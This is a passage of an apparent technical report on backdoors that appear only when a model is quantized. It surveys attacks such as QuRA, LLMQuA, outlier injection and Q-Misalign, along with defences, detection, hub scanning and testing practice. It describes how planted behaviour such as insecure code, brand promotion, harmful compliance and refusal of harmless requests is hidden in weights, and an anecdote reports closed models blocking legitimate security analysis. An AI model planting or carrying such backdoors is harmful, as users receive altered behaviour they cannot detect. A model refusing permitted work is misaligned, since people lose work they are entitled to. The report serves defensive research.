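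QuRA is weaker at 8 bits. Accuracy on the IMDb film reviews fell to 63.3%, compared with 90.3% for an ordinary 8-bit build, a drop that a user would notice. One image classifier, ResNet-18, put only 35.1% of triggered pictures from a standard ten-class set into the chosen class, down from 87.8% at 4 bits. Another, ViT, stayed above 98% throughout, so 8 bits isn't a reliable protection. Unlike the 2024 attack, which was often most effective at 8 bits, QuRA can change the model only by rounding, so finer steps limit how much it can change each weight.

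QuRA doesn't transfer directly to large language models, because their quantizers typically use small sample sets unrelated to any particular task and don't compute the gradients QuRA needs to decide which way to round. In *LLMQuA*, the same group (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a later attack that overcomes these limits. In one test, the attack reduced the accuracy of language models used as content moderators by up to 67.91% on items they had classified correctly before the attack. In another, quantized models refused over 90% of the harmless queries the attacker had targeted. General performance dropped negligibly on average.

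These attacks change whom a user has to trust. Quantizing the model personally with a trustworthy tool protects against a malicious quantizer, but not against a malicious original. Testing the full-precision model, however, is even less useful against a malicious quantizer, because the original contains no hidden behaviour to find.

### Other triggers and a comparison

Pruning and fine-tuning can activate hidden behaviour too. Tian and colleagues also built image classifiers whose backdoor appeared only after pruning, which sets some of a network's weights to zero. In *Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs*, Gloaguen and colleagues (2025) made language models whose malicious behaviour appeared after a user trained them further on harmless data.

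The success figures in the table below measure different behaviours on different models, so they can't be used to rank the attacks. The figures for outlier injection, Q-Misalign and adversarial contrastive learning come from Seo and colleagues' replications.

| Attack | Formats | Who quantizes | Models | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate intervals (Egashira and colleagues) | Nine GGUF k-quants, 2 to 6 bits | An honest uploader | 1.5 to 8 billion weights | Largest gaps of 88.7 points for insecure code, 85.0 for a brand name and 30.1 for refusal of harmless requests |
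| Outlier injection (*Widening the Gap*) | AWQ, GPTQ and GGUF i-quants; replicated in LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4 | The user or an honest uploader | 3 to 7 billion weights in the replication | Mean of 68.17% in the eight of nine combinations that worked |
| Q-Misalign | LLM.int8(), NF4, FP4 | The user | 1.5 to 3 billion weights | 78% to 85% of harmful requests carried out |
| Adversarial contrastive learning (Song and colleagues) | LLM.int8(), NF4, FP4 | The user | 1.5 to 3 billion weights | 88% to 92% of harmful requests carried out |
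| QuRA | 4-bit and 8-bit integers | The attacker | Image classifiers and BERT-base | 78% to 100% of triggered inputs at 4 bits, 35% to 100% at 8 bits |
| LLMQuA | Tampered quantization of language models | The attacker | Large language models | Over 90% of targeted queries refused; moderation accuracy down by up to 67.91% |

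## Defences against quantization-triggered models

Someone who wants to quantize a downloaded model safely has the published weights, a quantized copy of them and as much harmless text as they like. They usually don't have a trusted clean version of the model, and they don't know whether anyone has tampered with it or what the quantized copy might do. A defence is therefore of little use to them if they can tune it only by checking whether the planted behaviour has disappeared. Seo and colleagues avoid this problem in their defence, *ReQOR*, by fixing every setting in advance and using harmful prompts only to evaluate the result.

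The defender can use the published full-precision weights as a reference for the quantized copy, because the attack relies on those weights behaving well.

### Random noise

The simplest defence adds a small random number to each weight before quantization. Ma and colleagues had found that this could work on image classifiers. Egashira and colleagues tried it on the Phi-2 model they had built to write insecure code once quantized to 8 bits. The table gives the standard deviation of the noise, the percentage of completions without a vulnerability, and the percentage of problems solved on HumanEval, a programming test.

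| Noise | Secure code, full precision | Secure code, 8 bits | HumanEval, full precision | HumanEval, 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 18.5 | 48.7 | 43.6 |
| 0.0001 | 97.9 | 32.6 | 48.8 | 47.0 |
| 0.001 | 98.4 | 97.5 | 48.0 | 47.8 |
| 0.01 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 9.8 | 13.8 |

Noise of 0.001 removed the attack and left the model's coding ability intact. Ten times as much noise ruined the model.

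The example block shows why noise can work. After the attacker's repair, its weights are 0.70, 0.26, −0.06 and −0.04. The last three are each only 0.01 from a rounding boundary, on the side the attacker needs. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 has about a 31% chance of pushing each one across. The second weight then rounds to 0.3 about 69% of the time and to 0.2 otherwise, so its average quantized value is 0.269, close to the published 0.26. The block's average sum falls from 0.90 to about 0.87, below the 0.88 at which this imaginary model misbehaves. A single block's sum could still land on either side of 0.88, but a real layer adds up thousands of weights, so its total stays close to the average. Noise therefore makes the quantized copy follow the benign weights that the attacker published instead of the malicious ones they would otherwise round to.

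The right amount of noise depends on the width of the rounding steps. Over the same range of weights, 4-bit steps are about 18 times as wide as 8-bit ones, so a given amount of noise moves fewer weights across a boundary. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (Yang, Tsai and Yu, 2026) shows this effect in MobileNetV2, an image classifier, attacked with the interval method. Noise of 0.001 cut the attack success rate from 97.3% to 5.8% at 8 bits, but only to 82.8% at 4 bits. Noise of 0.01 cut the 4-bit rate to 32.8%, but also lowered the classifier's accuracy from 92.9% to 69.8%.

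A defender who knows nothing about the attack could choose the largest amount of noise that leaves general ability intact. On Phi-2 this rule would have given 0.001, the level that worked. On the 4-bit MobileNetV2 it would have left most of the attack in place without the defender knowing. Noise doesn't work against some attacks. When Yang and colleagues added it to a 4-bit ResNet-18 attacked with the older *Qu-ANTI-zation* method, the attack's success rate stayed above 96% at all three noise levels.

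Noise may also affect behaviour that nobody planted. Egashira and colleagues warn that its effects beyond benchmark scores are unclear. These effects are worth checking because, in Kaya's experiment, one random error of the same size as 4-bit rounding made a model comply with more jailbreaks.

### Changing which way weights round

Two defences from 2024 are more targeted, though both were designed for image classifiers. *Nearest is Not Dearest* (2024) traces these backdoors mainly to the rule that each weight rounds to its nearest quantized value. Its method, EFRAP, rounds some weights the other way while trying to preserve the network's activations. In *Purifying Quantization-conditioned Backdoors via Layer-wise Activation Correction with Distribution Approximation*, Li, Cai and colleagues leave the rounding unchanged and correct the quantized network's activations layer by layer to match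 the original's.

Yang and colleagues tested both methods on ResNet-18 with a 200-class image dataset. The attack success rate fell from at least 96.6% to at most 7.3% for every attack and bit width tested. On a 4-bit MobileNetV2 with the same dataset, the interval attack still succeeded 37% to 39% of the time, and accuracy fell from 33% to about 20%. Seo and colleagues add that both methods assume a fixed input. A language model's input includes its own earlier output, so small differences accumulate as it generates text.

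Yang and colleagues' own method, QVec, starts from the rounding errors. If *W* is the published model and *Q*(*W*) its quantized copy, they calculate

δ = *Q*(*W*) − *W*

*W*′ = *W* − αδ

and then quantize *W*′ instead of *W*. The correction moves every weight away from the value it was about to round to. In the repaired example block, δ is 0, 0.04, −0.04 and 0.04. With α = 0.3 the weights become 0.70, 0.248, −0.048 and −0.052, so the last three all cross a boundary. The quantized sum is then 0.8, and the model behaves.

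At α = 0.3, the method changes a weight's stored value if its rounding error exceeds about 38% of a step. If the weights were spread evenly over their intervals, it would change nearly a quarter of them. The method therefore changes many weights unrelated to the attack, and increases the rounding error of each one.

QVec worked well against the attacks that Yang and colleagues tried. Quantized copies of an attacked Gemma-2B had named McDonald's in 80% to 93% of replies, and QVec reduced this to 0.07% in LLM.int8(), FP4 and NF4. But adding noise of 0.001 achieved the same rate in both 4-bit formats, and 2.7% at 8 bits. In NF4, both defences lowered the MMLU score, from 38.9 to 31.9 with QVec and to 30.7 with noise. QVec did better than noise on insecure code. The 8-bit copy of an attacked StarCoder-1B wrote secure code 2.7% of the time without a defence, 48.4% with noise and 77.0% with QVec.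 With QVec, the copy wrote secure code more often than the published full-precision model, which did so 49.0% of the time.

Yang and colleagues choose α by keeping the values that preserve most of the model's ability and picking the one with the lowest attack success rate. Measuring that rate requires examples of the attack, which contradicts their assumption that the defender doesn't know what the attacker planted. Without examples, a defender can only fix α in advance or guess. If no value preserves enough ability, the procedure sets α to zero and leaves the model undefended, as happened in one of the 4-bit image tests.

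Two more defences adjust weights before quantization. FlipGuard changes the weights with the largest rounding errors, which lie closest to a boundary. According to Seo and colleagues, its developers chose how many weights to change based on attack success. The same group's QuantGuard, described in *Breaking the Rounding Trap* (Zheng, Du and colleagues, 2026), learns which weights should round the other way. Its training penalises changes in the model's outputs and large changes to its weights. QuantGuard needs only a small set of harmless text, so it meets the defender's standard, but it takes more computing than the other defences because it requires training. Zheng and colleagues tested it on six language models and report that it reduced attack success to about the level of a clean model.

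### Restoring part of the original computation

*ReQOR* leaves the quantized weights as they are and adds a correction beside them.

1. The quantized model writes up to 16 tokens in reply to each of 50 harmless prompts, while Seo and colleagues record the inputs that reach each layer.
2. They give the same inputs to the full-precision version of the layer and subtract one output from the other.
3. They find the directions in which these differences are largest, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition.
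4. In the finished model, they restore the full-precision output along those directions and leave the rest quantized.

Using the same inputs matters because errors build up. By the twentieth layer, the two models' signals differ mostly because of what happened in the first nineteen. Giving both versions of a layer one input isolates the difference that the layer's own rounding makes. For an input *z*, the repaired output is

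*f*<sub>Q</sub>(*z*) + [*f*<sub>F</sub>(*z*) − *f*<sub>Q</sub>(*z*)]*P*

where *f*<sub>Q</sub> and *f*<sub>F</sub> are the quantized and full-precision versions of the layer and *P* keeps only the chosen directions. The correction amounts to two thin matrices per layer, which Seo and colleagues calculate directly, without training. With 32 directions per layer, it increased the average size of their quantized models from 2.81 to 2.90 GiB, or about 3%.

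The choice of directions matters a great deal. In three test cases, restoring the 32 largest directions reduced attack success to zero, while restoring 32 random ones left it at 64%, 12% and 85%, compared with 76%, 18% and 89% without a defence. A single direction per layer was enough in all three cases. Seo and colleagues note that this doesn't mean they have located the backdoor. Correcting the largest errors in the weights, without looking at any inputs, also nearly eliminated these attacks once it used 32 directions. In another test, QERA, an existing method for recovering accuracy after quantization, did as well as *ReQOR* when it used the same inputs. The attack depends on the gap between the two models, and any method that closes enough of that gap seems to stop it.

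### How the defences compare

Seo and colleagues tested the newer defences on the same attacked models. The averages below, calculated from their results, cover four models, three interval-based attacks and three planted behaviours: naming a brand, refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. Each of the 36 combinations is an average over LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4. The MMLU column gives the change in points from the undefended quantized models. The last column covers outlier injection, the attack from *Widening the Gap*, in the eight settings where it worked.

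| Defence | Average attack success | Highest attack success | MMLU | Outlier injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 100.0% | – | 68.2% |
| Noise of 0.0001 | 7.4% | 47.6% | +1.5 | not tested |
| Noise of 0.001 | 1.0% | 10.9% | −0.7 | 58.7% |
| QVec, α = 0.3 | 0.9% | 6.2% | −6.9 | 65.6% |
| FlipGuard, 15% of weights | 6.7% | 33.1% | −1.9 | not tested |
| QuantGuard | 2.3% | 63.0% | +0.3 | 69.4% |
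| *ReQOR*, 32 directions | 1.7% | 11.8% | +1.3 | 6.9% |
| *ReQOR*, all directions found | 0.9% | 11.3% | +2.2 | 0.3% |

Against interval-based attacks, noise of 0.001 worked nearly as well as any other defence. The published models showed the planted behaviours only 1.4% of the time at full precision, so a better defence could have removed little more. QuantGuard's one bad result, 63.0%, came from a Gemma model that the attack had damaged so badly that it scored no better than guessing on MMLU. Without that model, QuantGuard's average would be 0.6%, the lowest in the table.

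The loss from QVec averaged 6.9 points but varied widely. By model, it was largest in Gemma 2 2B, at 11.4 points. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it was about 1 point for models attacked with the 2024 method and 13 for those attacked with adversarial contrastive learning. Seo and colleagues also used one value of α throughout, whereas Yang and colleagues' procedure would have rejected a value that did so much damage. The comparison is fair to a defender who can't see the attack, but it understates how well QVec would do with careful tuning.

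Outlier injection defeated every earlier defence that Seo and colleagues tried. In the example block, a planted weight of 7.0 made 0.33 round to zero. Adding noise of 0.001 leaves that weight far below the rounding boundary at 0.5. QVec moves it to 0.43, which still rounds to zero. QuantGuard could round it up, but the next value is 1.0, about three times the original weight. *ReQOR* isn't limited to the stored values, so it can add back what rounding erased.

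Yang and colleagues reported that QVec withstood an attacker who plants large weights, cutting the rate of brand mentions in a test on Gemma-2B from 89.7% to 0.3%. But their attacker added large weights to the 2024 method and still relied on keeping weights inside their intervals to hide the behaviour, which QVec can disrupt. In outlier injection, the large weights disable a part of the model that was suppressing the behaviour, and the other weights don't need to be near a boundary.

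At 3% extra memory, *ReQOR* also did worse than its average against outlier injection in Qwen2.5-7B, the largest model tested, which still complied with 22.0% of harmful requests in NF4 and 28.7% in FP4. The full version, which restores all the directions, lowered both rates to below 1.5% but increased the average model size to 4.90 GiB. The 32-bit originals averaged 9.74 GiB, so 16-bit copies would be about 4.87 GiB. A user with room for the full version could therefore skip quantization and run the original at 16 bits.

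Intermediate versions are possible. Collecting inputs from 10 prompts instead of 50 shrank the full correction for Qwen2.5-3B from about 2.6 GiB to under 0.6 GiB, and the 2024 attack's success rate stayed below 1%. Seo and colleagues didn't test this smaller version against outlier injection.

A defender who can't tell which models are malicious would have to apply a defence to all of them, so its effect on clean models matters too. Averaged over four clean models, MMLU fell by 1.6 points with FlipGuard, 0.8 with noise, 0.5 with QVec and less than 0.1 with QuantGuard, and rose by 1.5 with the full version of *ReQOR*. The drops are small, but the test measured only MMLU and TruthfulQA, so it doesn't show whether the defences change how often a clean model refuses harmful or harmless requests.

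The comparison comes from the developers of one of the methods and covers only three simple formats. It does not include GGUF, GPTQ or AWQ builds, which most people download.

### Attacks these defences don't cover

All the newer defences assume that the attacker tampered with the published model and that the quantization tool can be trusted. Yang and colleagues say that QVec doesn't apply when the attacker supplies the tool.

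An attacker can also succeed without changing the model or the quantizer. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an attack that uses only an adapter, of the kind people share to give a model a new skill. The adapter behaves well on the full-precision model and maliciously on a quantized one, and the attacker doesn't need to know which format the victim will choose. Inspecting only the base model won't reveal the attack. *ReQOR* might help, since it brings the base model's outputs closer to full precision, but Seo and colleagues didn't test this.

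*ReQOR* also depends on the published model being benign. If that model contains an ordinary backdoor, restoring its computation preserves the backdoor. Quantization doesn't reliably remove ordinary backdoors either. Yang and colleagues cite work in which backdoors survived quantization at full strength or became stronger, while the signals that detection tools use grew weaker.

### Detection

Most backdoor detectors search a model for unusual activations, gradients or neurons linked to hidden behaviour. In a quantization-triggered model, that behaviour is dormant at full precision. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026) notes that most methods can't detect compression-triggered backdoors before compression. It proposes a defence for image classifiers against both these and ordinary backdoors.

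Comparing a model's quantized and full-precision versions looks more promising. Seo and colleagues ran harmless text through three attacked models and their clean counterparts, and measured how far each layer's quantized output was from its full-precision output. The differences were 15% to 21% larger in the attacked models. They were also more concentrated, with the largest single direction accounting for 32% to 40% of the squared difference, compared with 16% to 25% in the clean models.

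A 30% cutoff would classify all six models correctly, but six models are far too few to set a threshold. Clean values vary considerably between model families, and a defender doesn't have the clean counterpart for comparison. The experiment also doesn't show how benign fine-tuning changes the measure. If fine-tuning alone concentrates the differences, a detector based on them would flag many harmless models.

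Yang and colleagues also found that quantization consistently made the planted replies more likely across prompts in attacked models, whereas it made little difference in clean ones. This is good evidence about how the attack works, but defenders can't use it to detect an unknown attack, because measuring the change requires knowing which replies the attacker planted.

Unusual weights are easier to check for, since they are visible in the published file. Outlier injection, for example, needs a few very large weights. Egashira and colleagues suggest using the distribution of weight sizes to estimate how vulnerable a model is. But vulnerability isn't evidence of an attack, since a model can have many large weights to begin with, as Phi-2 did. A model without unusually large weights could also have been attacked, because the interval method doesn't need them.

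Even a clear difference in behaviour can be ambiguous. Dardini and colleagues assume an attacker who makes the malicious behaviour look like a natural limitation of the model. A user who sees a 4-bit translation confuse two terms will probably blame the low precision.

None of these methods can certify that a model is safe, because none can show that the quantized copy behaves acceptably on every input, including untested ones. The published results show only that particular planted behaviours became rare on particular prompts. Seo and colleagues used 150 prompts per test. If a behaviour never appears in 150 replies, its true rate could still be as high as 2%, and a test of that size would miss a one-in-a-thousand behaviour 86% of the time. The planted behaviours in their attacks also needed no special trigger in the prompt. They note that an attacker might design a model whose quantized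 and unquantized versions differ very little on harmless text, but leave that case to future work.

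## How open-weight models are released, converted and checked in practice

Developers, converters, model hubs and the makers of programs that run models locally, such as Ollama, could each test how a model behaves or apply one of the defences from the previous section. But the checks they publish mostly cover whether the model is still capable and whether its files contain malicious code.

### Who makes the quantized copies

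Outsiders make nearly all GGUF conversions of Alibaba's Qwen models. By August 2026 Hugging Face held 28,531 of these conversions, and Qwen's own team had published only 54. The figures come from Hugging Face's summer report on its own site, as summarised in The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). According to a passage of the same report quoted by Constellation Research, Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized builds, is the third-largest source of derivatives (models made from someone else's), behind Qwen and Google. A fault in an Unsloth build could therefore spread to the models that other people make from it.

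In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) estimates that independent developers accounted for 39% of all downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022. Many of them are individuals and small groups who quantize, adapt and redistribute other people's models. The estimate draws on *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

The number of builds is growing quickly. In May 2026, Hugging Face's chief executive counted 176,000 public GGUF models on the site, about one in fifteen of its public models (Delangue, 2026, *Local AI is having its moment!*). Uploaders had added about 5,100 a month from October to February and about 9,200 a month in March and April. At the spring rate, the total would have reached about 240,000 by early December. The 2025 figure of over 70,000 covered only k-quants, so comparing it with the 176,000 would overstate the growth.

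The AI Wire reports much faster growth, with the number of repositories that declare the GGUF library rising 464% in seven months. Delangue's monthly figures are far too small to account for an increase that large, so much of it probably came from uploaders labelling existing files.

Downloads are harder to count because people can get the same model through several programs. The instructions in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* list Hugging Face, Ollama and LM Studio as separate routes. The model had 3.6 million downloads in one month on Hugging Face alone. Egashira and colleagues' 2025 estimate of over 100 million k-quant downloads was for popular local programs.

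Download totals for a whole hub are a poor measure of how many people use chat models. Models with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all-time downloads on Hugging Face, and those with more than 100 billion for 1%. These totals include models that don't chat, so they don't show that most users run the tiny chat models in which audits found the largest losses of refusal. One of the most downloaded small models, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, turns text into numbers for search, and software fetched it 1.55 billion times in seven months.

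Converters also have to work fast, because interest in a model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face. *Four weeks of open weights* (2026), a survey of 15 notable releases from June and July 2026, includes a Tencent model whose official GGUF builds followed within eleven days. That is quick for a developer, but it is about a quarter of the average period of interest, and third parties can publish their own builds in the meantime. Testing each build carefully for safety would lengthen the wait.

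The main conversion tool, llama.cpp, began as a quick experiment. Georgi Gerganov released it in March 2023 to run a 4-bit model on a MacBook, with the warning "I have no idea if it works correctly" (Willison, 2026, *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*). His company, ggml.ai, joined Hugging Face in February 2026. Hugging Face now has both the llama.cpp team and the site where people share converted models, so it could add a test of behaviour to the tool or the site.

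### Models released at low precision

Some developers train and release a model at low precision so that the weights they test don't differ from the ones people download. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. The larger gpt-oss model has 117 billion weights, most of them in "experts", sub-networks of which only a few are used for each token. The expert weights are stored in the low-precision format MXFP4. OpenAI states that "all evals were performed with the same MXFP4 quantization". If "all" includes the safety tests, OpenAI measured refusal on the same weights that people download.

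The Chinese company Moonshot AI does something similar with its Kimi models. Its choices affect many users, because Chinese developers now lead in open models. Lambert and Brand (2026), who track about 1,500 leading open models, found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened their lead.

*Kimi K2 Thinking*, Moonshot AI's model card for a model with a trillion weights, reports that ordinary quantization often substantially lowers the performance of reasoning models, which write very long replies. Moonshot therefore simulated 4-bit integer rounding of the experts in the final stages of training. It calls the resulting speedup "lossless", but the card gives scores only at 4 bits, so readers can't check that claim.

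Kimi K3, released in the summer of 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. According to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the company simulated MXFP4 rounding during training, starting with supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns to answer as an assistant. Any later refusal training would therefore have included the simulated rounding. The card doesn't state the precision at which Moonshot tested the model, although the card for K2 Thinking does.

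Moonshot released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026, and its weights were on Hugging Face by early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Moonshot AI calls it the company's most capable open model. Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights, Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. This safety measure could survive conversion better than refusal training. If the model never learned from that data, quantization can't bring the knowledge back, though it sometimes does after unlearning.

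A June 2026 listing on Hugging Face includes a Gemma 4 repository with "qat-q4_0-unquantized" in its name. The name suggests that Google trained the weights to withstand rounding to Q4_0, a simple 4-bit GGUF format, but left the rounding to others. Such a model should suffer less from quantization, but whoever rounds it still produces a file that Google may not have tested.

Releasing a model at low precision also removes the trigger for attacks that depend on rounding, as long as people run the released file unchanged, but many use a converted version instead. The page for gpt-oss-120b has listed 54 further quantizations, and the page for Kimi K2 Thinking has listed 13. Some people convert a model to get a smaller file, and others to get a format that suits their hardware.

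Every such conversion can introduce new rounding errors. Suppose a developer trains and tests the example block from the start of the report at 4 bits, with steps of 0.1, so the second weight is exactly 0.3. Someone then converts the block to another 4-bit format with steps of 0.0875. The nearest value to 0.3 is now 0.2625, so the weight changes by almost 0.04 even though both files use 4 bits.

Converting to higher precision doesn't recover the original weights either. Moonshot explains how to unpack K2 Thinking into a 16-bit file, but that file contains the same rounded values in a larger format. In the example, the weight would still be 0.3, whatever its value before rounding. Auditors of such a model should compare each build with the low-precision release, since those are the weights the developer tested.

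### What developers and converters test

The model card for Kimi K3 reports results on 45 benchmarks of reasoning, coding, office work and vision, none of which measures refusal of harmful requests. In a footnote about a programming test that includes some cybersecurity and safety-related tasks, Moonshot counts how often competing models refused. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10 of the 80 tasks, GPT-5.5 refused 3, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 1 and handed 13 to a fallback. The card gives no such count for Kimi K3.

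Converters follow the developer's example. In August 2026, NVIDIA (2026) published a version of Kimi K3 for its own graphics processors. NVIDIA converted the experts from MXFP4 to NVFP4, another 4-bit format, and some of the 16-bit attention weights to 8 bits. It then ran both versions on the same six benchmarks with the same sampling settings. The table also shows Moonshot's published scores for the original, where available.

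| Benchmark | Original, Moonshot's card | Original, NVIDIA's test | Conversion, NVIDIA's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 93.5 | 93.2 | 92.8 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 58.7 | 58.4 | 58.6 |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 74.7 | 74.4 | 74.9 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 81.6 | 75.0 | 75.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 88.3 | 80.3 | 80.2 |
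| Tau2-bench Telecom (customer service) | – | 80.6 | 79.8 |

The conversion changed no score by more than 0.8 points, which is good evidence that it preserved general ability. But NVIDIA's Terminal-Bench score for the original model was 8 points below Moonshot's, and Moonshot had used its own software to run the model on that test. Anyone comparing NVIDIA's conversion with Moonshot's published figure would wrongly conclude that the conversion had done serious damage. The same mistake is possible with refusal rates, as Kadadekar's change of software between builds showed.

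None of the six benchmarks measures refusal, truthfulness or bias, so the table can't show whether NVIDIA's conversion still declines what the original declined.

Smaller groups and individuals who convert models test them less. The uploader of *Kimi-K2.6-MXFP4* converted an official release with 4-bit weights to a different 4-bit format and reported one benchmark, MMLU, on which accuracy fell from 89.6% to 89.1%. The test compared the probabilities of the possible answers and didn't use the chat template. This is a reasonable way to measure knowledge, but it leaves out the format in which the model learned to refuse. The makers of *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*, another conversion, compared it with the original on four tests of ability.

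NVIDIA says in the model card that developers who build the model into a product need to test it further for that use and should make sure it meets their industry's requirements. It also warns that the model may give toxic or biased replies, which it attributes to the original model's training data. NVIDIA doesn't mention that the conversion itself could have changed the model's behaviour.

This division of work might be reasonable if the deployer were another large company. NVIDIA's conversion of Kimi K3 is about 1.6 terabytes, and NVIDIA tested it on eight of its most powerful processors, so whoever runs it probably has engineers who could test it. Someone who downloads a 5 GB file to a laptop usually has neither the original model to compare it with nor a set of harmful prompts to try.

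Quantization can cause practical problems whether it makes a model less cautious or more cautious. The AI Wire reports that after an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the company's staff tried to analyse the captured attack code with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. The staff finished the analysis on their own machines with a quantized copy of GLM-5.2, an open model. If quantization had made that copy more cautious than the original, it could have refused too.

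### What a model hub scans for

Hugging Face scans uploaded files, mainly for malicious code. Much of this scanning concerns pickle, the default format for weights in the PyTorch library. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding a stored object, and an attacker can write instructions that run a program on the user's computer when they load the file. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes how the hub lists the functions that each pickle file imports, so that users can look for suspicious ones.

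Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that a general malware scanner also checks every file and runs each time someone changes a repository or visits its page. If the scanner finds an unsafe file, the hub warns users and advises the owner to remove it.

Two security companies, JFrog and Protect AI, also scan the files. Hugging Face has a *Third-party scanner* page on each company's product. The JFrog page notes that files for the Keras library can hide code, as pickle files can. According to the other page, Protect AI's product looks for attacks through pickle, Keras and other formats. In *4M Models Scanned*, Protect AI reports having checked four million models and describes how its scanners trace what the code in a file would do when it runs.

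A quantization-triggered model contains no malicious code for these scanners to detect. Its weights are ordinary numbers, and the harm is in the text it generates. The four million scans therefore can't show whether such models are in circulation. Safer file formats don't help either. Hugging Face developed safetensors to store weights without the risk of running code, but those weights can still belong to a malicious model.

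The security menu in Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists scans for malware, pickle files and leaked secrets (such as passwords), as well as two-factor authentication, access controls and signed changes. None of the listed features tests how a model behaves, before or after quantization.

Testing the most popular builds might be manageable, though testing every build would be a huge task. Hugging Face reports that the 200 most downloaded models, about 0.01% of the total, receive 49.6% of all downloads. Many of these aren't chat models and wouldn't need a refusal test. This approach would suit accidental changes best, because a fault in a popular build affects many people and lasts until someone replaces the file. It would work less well against an attacker, whose new model starts with few downloads and could reach victims before it was popular enough to be tested.

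### Signatures and repeatable conversions

Hugging Face advises users to load models from people and organisations they trust and to rely on signed commits. A commit is a recorded change to a repository. The uploader signs it with a private key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who made the change and that nobody has altered it since.

Checking a signature would reveal whether someone else had replaced a trusted uploader's file, but not whether the uploader converted the model correctly or the original was safe.

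Hugging Face also displays a "model tree" that links a build to the model it came from. For example, the page for NVIDIA's conversion lists Kimi K3 as the base model. Users can follow the link to find the original for comparison, but it doesn't show how the two differ.

Repeating the conversion would be a stronger check. The basic k-quant method uses no sample text and makes no random choices, so two people who start from the same weights and use the same version of llama.cpp should get the same quantized values. If an uploader stated which weights and version they used, anyone with enough memory could recreate the file and compare the two. The uploader would also have to share the importance matrix if the build used one. Small differences between processors might change a few values, so the comparison may need some tolerance.

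This check would catch an uploader who tampered with the rounding, as in QuRA, because the altered values wouldn't match a correct conversion. It can't detect an original model that an attacker has altered, or accidental damage to refusals, because in both cases the values would still match.

### Hosted models

People who use a model through a company's servers don't receive the model file, so they can't scan it, check its signature or repeat the conversion, and must rely on what the host discloses. In its catalogue of hosted models, NVIDIA states that Kimi K3 uses MXFP4 weights and 8-bit activations. In the section on testing, NVIDIA gives only "undisclosed" for how the data was collected, how it was labelled and its other properties.

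A host also decides more than the format of the weights. NVIDIA's recommended launch command for its conversion of Kimi K3 stores the KV cache at 8 bits and limits each conversation to 196,608 tokens, although the model can handle 1,048,576. The model also needs a software patch to run correctly in this set-up. Two hosts could truthfully advertise the same NVFP4 weights and still give different replies if one compressed the cache further, and cache compression alone can weaken refusal. To find out whether a hosted model behaves like the one the developer released, a customer has to send both the same prompts and compare the replies.

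## Testing a quantized model against its original

Testing only the original model and then deploying a quantized copy leaves what Dardini and colleagues call a validation–deployment gap. To close it, a tester gives both versions the same prompts and compares the replies. Software, prompt format and labelling can also affect the results, so the tester has to keep them the same for both versions or measure their effect.

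### Setting up the comparison

The tester should use the exact file that people will run, because a method's name and bit width don't identify a build. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared 4-bit GPTQ and AWQ builds across eight pairings of model and benchmark. In five, a different random draw from the same sample text changed which method scored higher.

The tester should also test the quantized model in the program that will run it. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) found that a 4-bit build of Llama-3.3-70B averaged 18% accuracy in vLLM, a popular program for serving models, compared with 57% for the original. The drop was much smaller when they spot-checked the build in the Transformers library, which suggests a bug in vLLM. A tester who used only Transformers could have approved the build without seeing how badly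 it performed in vLLM.

Both versions need prompts formatted with the same chat template. In *SORRY-Bench* (2024), an incorrect template raised the share of unsafe requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat fulfilled from 14% to 44%, a larger change than most that audits have attributed to quantization. Such faults are easy to miss. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a test in which Kimi K2 made 218 successful tool calls out of a possible 1,200 or more, mainly because the software left out the marker that opens the model's turn. Correcting the prompt format raised the number to about 1,000. Kaya guarded against differences in prompt format by converting each prompt to token IDs and sending the same IDs to both programs.

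Some quantized builds come with a changed chat template. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) treats templates as a place where attackers can hide a backdoor, but it also shows that a template and system prompt written for safety can together increase refusals of malicious requests. If the template has changed, the tester should run the build with the original's template to isolate the effect of the weights, and again with its own template to see what users will get.

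The prompts should include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, and harmless requests that resemble each kind. Kaya's 4-bit Qwen3-4B showed no clear change on harmful jailbreaks or on the plainly worded XSTest prompts. But it refused 12.4% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, compared with 21.0% at full precision.

### Checking the judge, the set-up and the build

A judge model can make different errors on the two versions, so people need to label a sample of replies from each, without knowing which version wrote them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to use such labels to correct a judge's figures. If the judge catches a share *s* of harmful replies and correctly clears a share *c* of the others, then

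true rate = (measured rate + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1)

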